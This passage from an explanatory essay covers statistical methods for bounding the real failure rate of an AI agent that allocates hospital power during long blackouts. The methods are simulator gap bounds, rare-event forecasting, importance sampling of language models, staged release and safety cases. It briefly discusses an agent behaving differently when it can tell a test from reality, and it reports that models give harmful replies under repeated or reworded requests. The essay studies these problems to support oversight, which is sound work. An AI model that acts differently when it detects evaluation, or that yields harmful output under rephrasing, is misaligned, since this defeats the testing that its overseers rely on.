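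Waymo could collect this evidence because it put cars on public roads before it had such proof, and because injuries are common enough to count. In 2013, Americans suffered about 77 injuries and about one death per 100 million miles driven. The hospital network has no milder, more frequent event that it could count in place of a third day without power.

The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, a point Strigini (2025) makes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* while defending the 2016 conclusion. Strictly speaking, the network would have to restart its count whenever it retrained the agent.

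### Why 0.1% does not carry over to real blackouts

The simulator produces some situations more often than reality does and others less often. Let S(x) be the probability of situation x in the simulator and R(x) its probability in reality. The total variation distance between them is

d = ½ × the sum of |R(x) − S(x)| over all situations x

It runs from 0, when the two match exactly, to 1, when they have nothing in common. If the agent is equally likely to fail in a given situation whether it is simulated or real, then

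real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + d

Going from the simulator to reality shifts a share d of the probability from some situations to others. In the worst case, the agent never fails in the situations that become rarer and always fails in the ones that become more common.

Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| Fuel deliveries | Share of simulated blackouts | Share of real blackouts |
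|---|---|---|
| Arrive on time | 90% | 60% |
| Arrive late | 10% | 20% |
| Stop completely | 0% | 20% |

The differences are 30, 10 and 20 percentage points, so d is half their sum, or 30%. A simulated failure rate of 0.1% is then compatible with a real rate of up to 30.1%.

Nobody at the network knows the real shares, and three blackouts are too few to estimate them from. Suppose the engineers build the simulator without using the three real blackouts, then find that it can produce everything those blackouts contained. By the zero-failure formula, up to 63% of real blackouts could still contain something it can't produce. That figure applies only to blackouts like those three, none of which lasted into a third day.

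The bound also doesn't help if the agent can tell a real blackout from a simulated one. The cues that distinguish them are then part of the situation, so real and simulated situations barely overlap and d is close to 1.

### Limiting how much more often dangers occur in reality

The 30.1% bound is too pessimistic about late deliveries. They are twice as common in reality as in the simulator, which can at most double the failures they cause, and the agent almost never failed when it practiced with them.

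More generally, suppose the network can justify a limit k on how many times more often any dangerous situation occurs in reality than in the simulator. The real failure rate is then at most k times the simulated one. No k is large enough for a danger that the simulator never produces, so those dangers need a separate term:

real failure rate ≤ k × simulated failure rate + u

Here u is the share of real blackouts that contain a danger missing from the simulator. In the table, k is 2 and u is 20%, which gives a limit of 20.2%. If the network could also show that u was zero, the limit would fall to 0.2%.

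The developer can reduce k by simulating known dangers more often than it expects them to occur. If deliveries stop in half of all simulated blackouts, they can stop at most twice as often in real ones. The details still have to match, because a simulated fuel shortage in which every gauge works may be much easier than a real one. The network could use maintenance logs to justify a value of k for generator failures, but none of these measures reduces u.

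### Forecasting from the worst test prompts

Developers also have ways to estimate failures too rare to show up in an ordinary test. *PosteriorBench* (2026) explains that developers need these estimates because people use a released model far more often, and on more varied inputs, than its testers did.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a prompt can be dangerous even if the model handled it well once. Their method has four steps:

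1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p that the model's reply shows the unwanted behavior.
2. Keep the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each p to the score −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of how rare such bad prompts are.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

On such a line, −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 fails with probability 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. In base 10, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third, it will be about 2.7 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. Those prompts would fail about 0.2% and 1.7% of the time.

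Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

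The method assumes that the worst probabilities keep following the line, and that the test prompts come from the same distribution as later ones. Jones and colleagues studied what happens when the number of prompts changes, not when the type does. The network could simulate 1,000 blackouts and use the method to forecast the worst of 100,000. But if fuel arrives in all 1,000, the ten worst contain no information about a blackout in which no fuel arrives.

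### Importance sampling

Another approach is to make failures more common on purpose and then correct for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, steer a model's activations to create an unsafe version of it and collect k replies to a prompt. They then estimate how often the original model would give a harmful reply as

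estimate = (1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x) / q(x) over the k replies

where h(x) is 1 if reply x is harmful and 0 if not, p(x) is the reply's probability under the original model, and q(x) is its probability under the unsafe one.

Suppose a harmful reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance under the original model and a 1 in 10 chance under the unsafe one. About 50 of 500 replies from the unsafe model will be harmful, and each gets a weight of 0.001. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct answer, 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would contain no harmful replies about 95% of the time.

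Models that seem safe do fail when people keep asking. When Angell and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the replies were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, the model answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. Importance sampling gave estimates similar to those from this brute-force sampling, using 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

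The estimates also varied greatly with wording. The model Phi-4 had an estimated probability of about one in a million of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% when asked how xenophobic beliefs can be "most potently spread". A test with only one phrasing of each request would have missed this difference.

For importance sampling to work, the unsafe version must be able to produce every kind of failure that the original can. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), if it produces one kind too rarely, the few examples that turn up get enormous weights, which makes the estimate erratic. If none turns up, the estimate leaves that failure out. For example, a hospital agent steered towards recklessness might often cut power to an operation but seldom wrongly trust an old battery reading. The method also needs access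 to the model's weights and a reliable judge, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on single replies without written reasoning.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested a related form of importance sampling that searches for rare inputs instead of rare replies. They used tiny models with one, two or four layers, for which earlier researchers had measured the true rates of rare events using 4.3 billion random inputs. The events had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest ones, the search often found no input that caused the event, so the estimate was zero.

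An older method that recombines parts of the model's activations avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method was less biased, but its errors varied more from one event to the next. The best method depended on how heavily the comparison penalized underestimates. Parulekar and Liu treat all such estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified limits.

Williams and colleagues suggest a similar correction for replayed conversations, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Developers could replay more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and then adjust for the oversampling. All of these methods can reveal rare failures, but only in the situations that developers sample, so they can't show what the agent does when the fuel trucks stop unless the sample includes that situation.

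### Gathering real cases at limited risk

Real outages can show the network what its simulator lacks, and it can learn from them without giving the agent control of the power.

The agent could start by giving advice without authority. During every outage, however short, it would receive live readings and propose an allocation each hour while the controllers made the decisions. The controllers should write down their own choice before they see the agent's, so that it doesn't influence them. This would test the agent on real sensor faults and garbled messages, and a bad proposal would harm nobody. But because the controllers' choices determine what happens next, the agent would never face the results of its own mistakes.

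Next, the agent's proposals could take effect once a controller approved them. A proposal that breaks the policy should count as a failure even if the controller stops it, so the network can learn about failures before they do harm. Someone who has approved fifty good proposals may barely read the next one. The network could measure this by inserting bad proposals into drills and counting how many the controllers catch. If they catch 90%, they may still catch a smaller share of the agent's real mistakes, because an old battery reading could mislead both the controller and the agent.

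After that, the agent could take some reversible actions alone, such as moving power away from an office building. Whether an action is reversible depends on the circumstances. A power cut to a ward whose ventilators have four-hour batteries is reversible only if someone notices it and can reach the controls within four hours. Burned diesel can't be recovered, so the agent also needs a limit on how much it can use.

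The release should be narrow as well. The agent might manage two hospitals for the first 12 hours of an outage and then hand over to the controllers. A clean record would be evidence only for those hospitals and hours. The network would need new evidence before extending the agent's authority to a third hospital or a second day.

### Stopping rules and early reviews

The network should decide in advance what would make it take authority away from the agent. One breach of the surgery rule, or one situation that the simulator can't produce, might be enough. A named person should be able to switch the agent off without first having to settle whether the case was exceptional.

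Rules fixed in advance also prevent the developer from retesting until the agent gets lucky. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 299 trials without a failure. If the developer revises the agent after each failed test without improving it, the chance that at least one of the first ten versions passes is about 40%. The network should therefore record every attempt, including those by abandoned versions.

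With so few real cases, doctors and engineers should review all of them, including the ones that went well, because a good result may have depended on a controller's correction or a truck that happened to arrive early. For each outage, the engineers should list everything the simulator couldn't have produced. These items are the most direct evidence about u.

They should also write down forecasts beforehand and compare them with what happens, as Williams and colleagues do for new models. The network could forecast how many proposals the controllers will reject and how many deliveries will be late. If it gets these forecasts wrong for a six-hour outage, it has little reason to trust the ones it makes for a four-day outage.

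### Stating the assumptions in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written them for regulators. The network's safety case would start with a specific claim, such as "the agent will break the doctors' policy in fewer than 6% of blackouts". It would then break the claim down into smaller ones and give the evidence for each. Where no test supports a step, the network would state it as an assumption:

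| Assumption | Support | What would cast doubt on it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts the same in simulated and real blackouts | Paired runs with and without the word "exercise" | A consistent difference between its advice in drills and in real outages |
| No simulated danger is more than five times as common in reality | Maintenance logs for generators, engineers' estimates for fuel | More late deliveries than the engineers allowed for |
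| At most 5% of real blackouts contain a danger that the simulator lacks | Engineers' judgment | Such a danger in one of the first few outages |
| The agent is the one that passed the tests | Version records | Any retraining or change to its tools |

With these numbers, the upper limit on the real failure rate is 5 × 0.1% + 5%, or 5.5%. Nearly all of it comes from the third assumption, which rests only on judgment. Running 30,000 simulated blackouts instead of 3,000 would lower the limit only to 5.05%. Interviewing people who have worked through long blackouts elsewhere would be more useful, but without this calculation the managers might have paid for the extra runs instead.

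A reader of the safety case should be able to challenge each assumption separately. For each one, the network should state who accepted it and what the controllers will do if it turns out to be false during a blackout. An assumption about fuel deliveries, for example, is much less dangerous if every hospital keeps a fuel reserve that the agent can't touch.

### When the first event may be the catastrophe

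Staged release works best when small failures come first and resemble the large ones. Waymo's cars had minor crashes that engineers could study. In a long blackout, there may be no minor failures before a serious one. After 40 clean short outages, the zero-failure limit on the failure rate in short outages would be about 7%, but the network would have learned almost nothing about how the agent performs on the third day of a long one. An agent that plans fuel badly can appear to work perfectly until the last truck fails to arrive at hour 48, and several hospitals may then run out of diesel on the same night.

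Pooling records with other hospital networks would help. If thirty networks each have one long blackout every ten years, together they have about three a year. But a single storm could cause several of those blackouts, so the cases would not be independent. If all the networks used the same agent, it could make the same mistake everywhere before anyone had time to learn from the first case.

For its first long blackout, the network should therefore rely mainly on measures that limit damage no matter how often the agent fails. It could install a switch that physically prevents the agent from cutting power to an operating theater. It could also have the agent go back to only giving advice after hour 31, where the real records end.

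The drawback of this caution is that by hour 60 the controllers may have hardly slept, and the agent's decisions could be better than theirs. The network should decide beforehand who may give the agent more authority in an emergency, and for which actions. It should also have the doctors prepare a simple fallback allocation, so that exhausted controllers have an option besides carrying on alone or handing everything to an agent that has never worked through a real third day.
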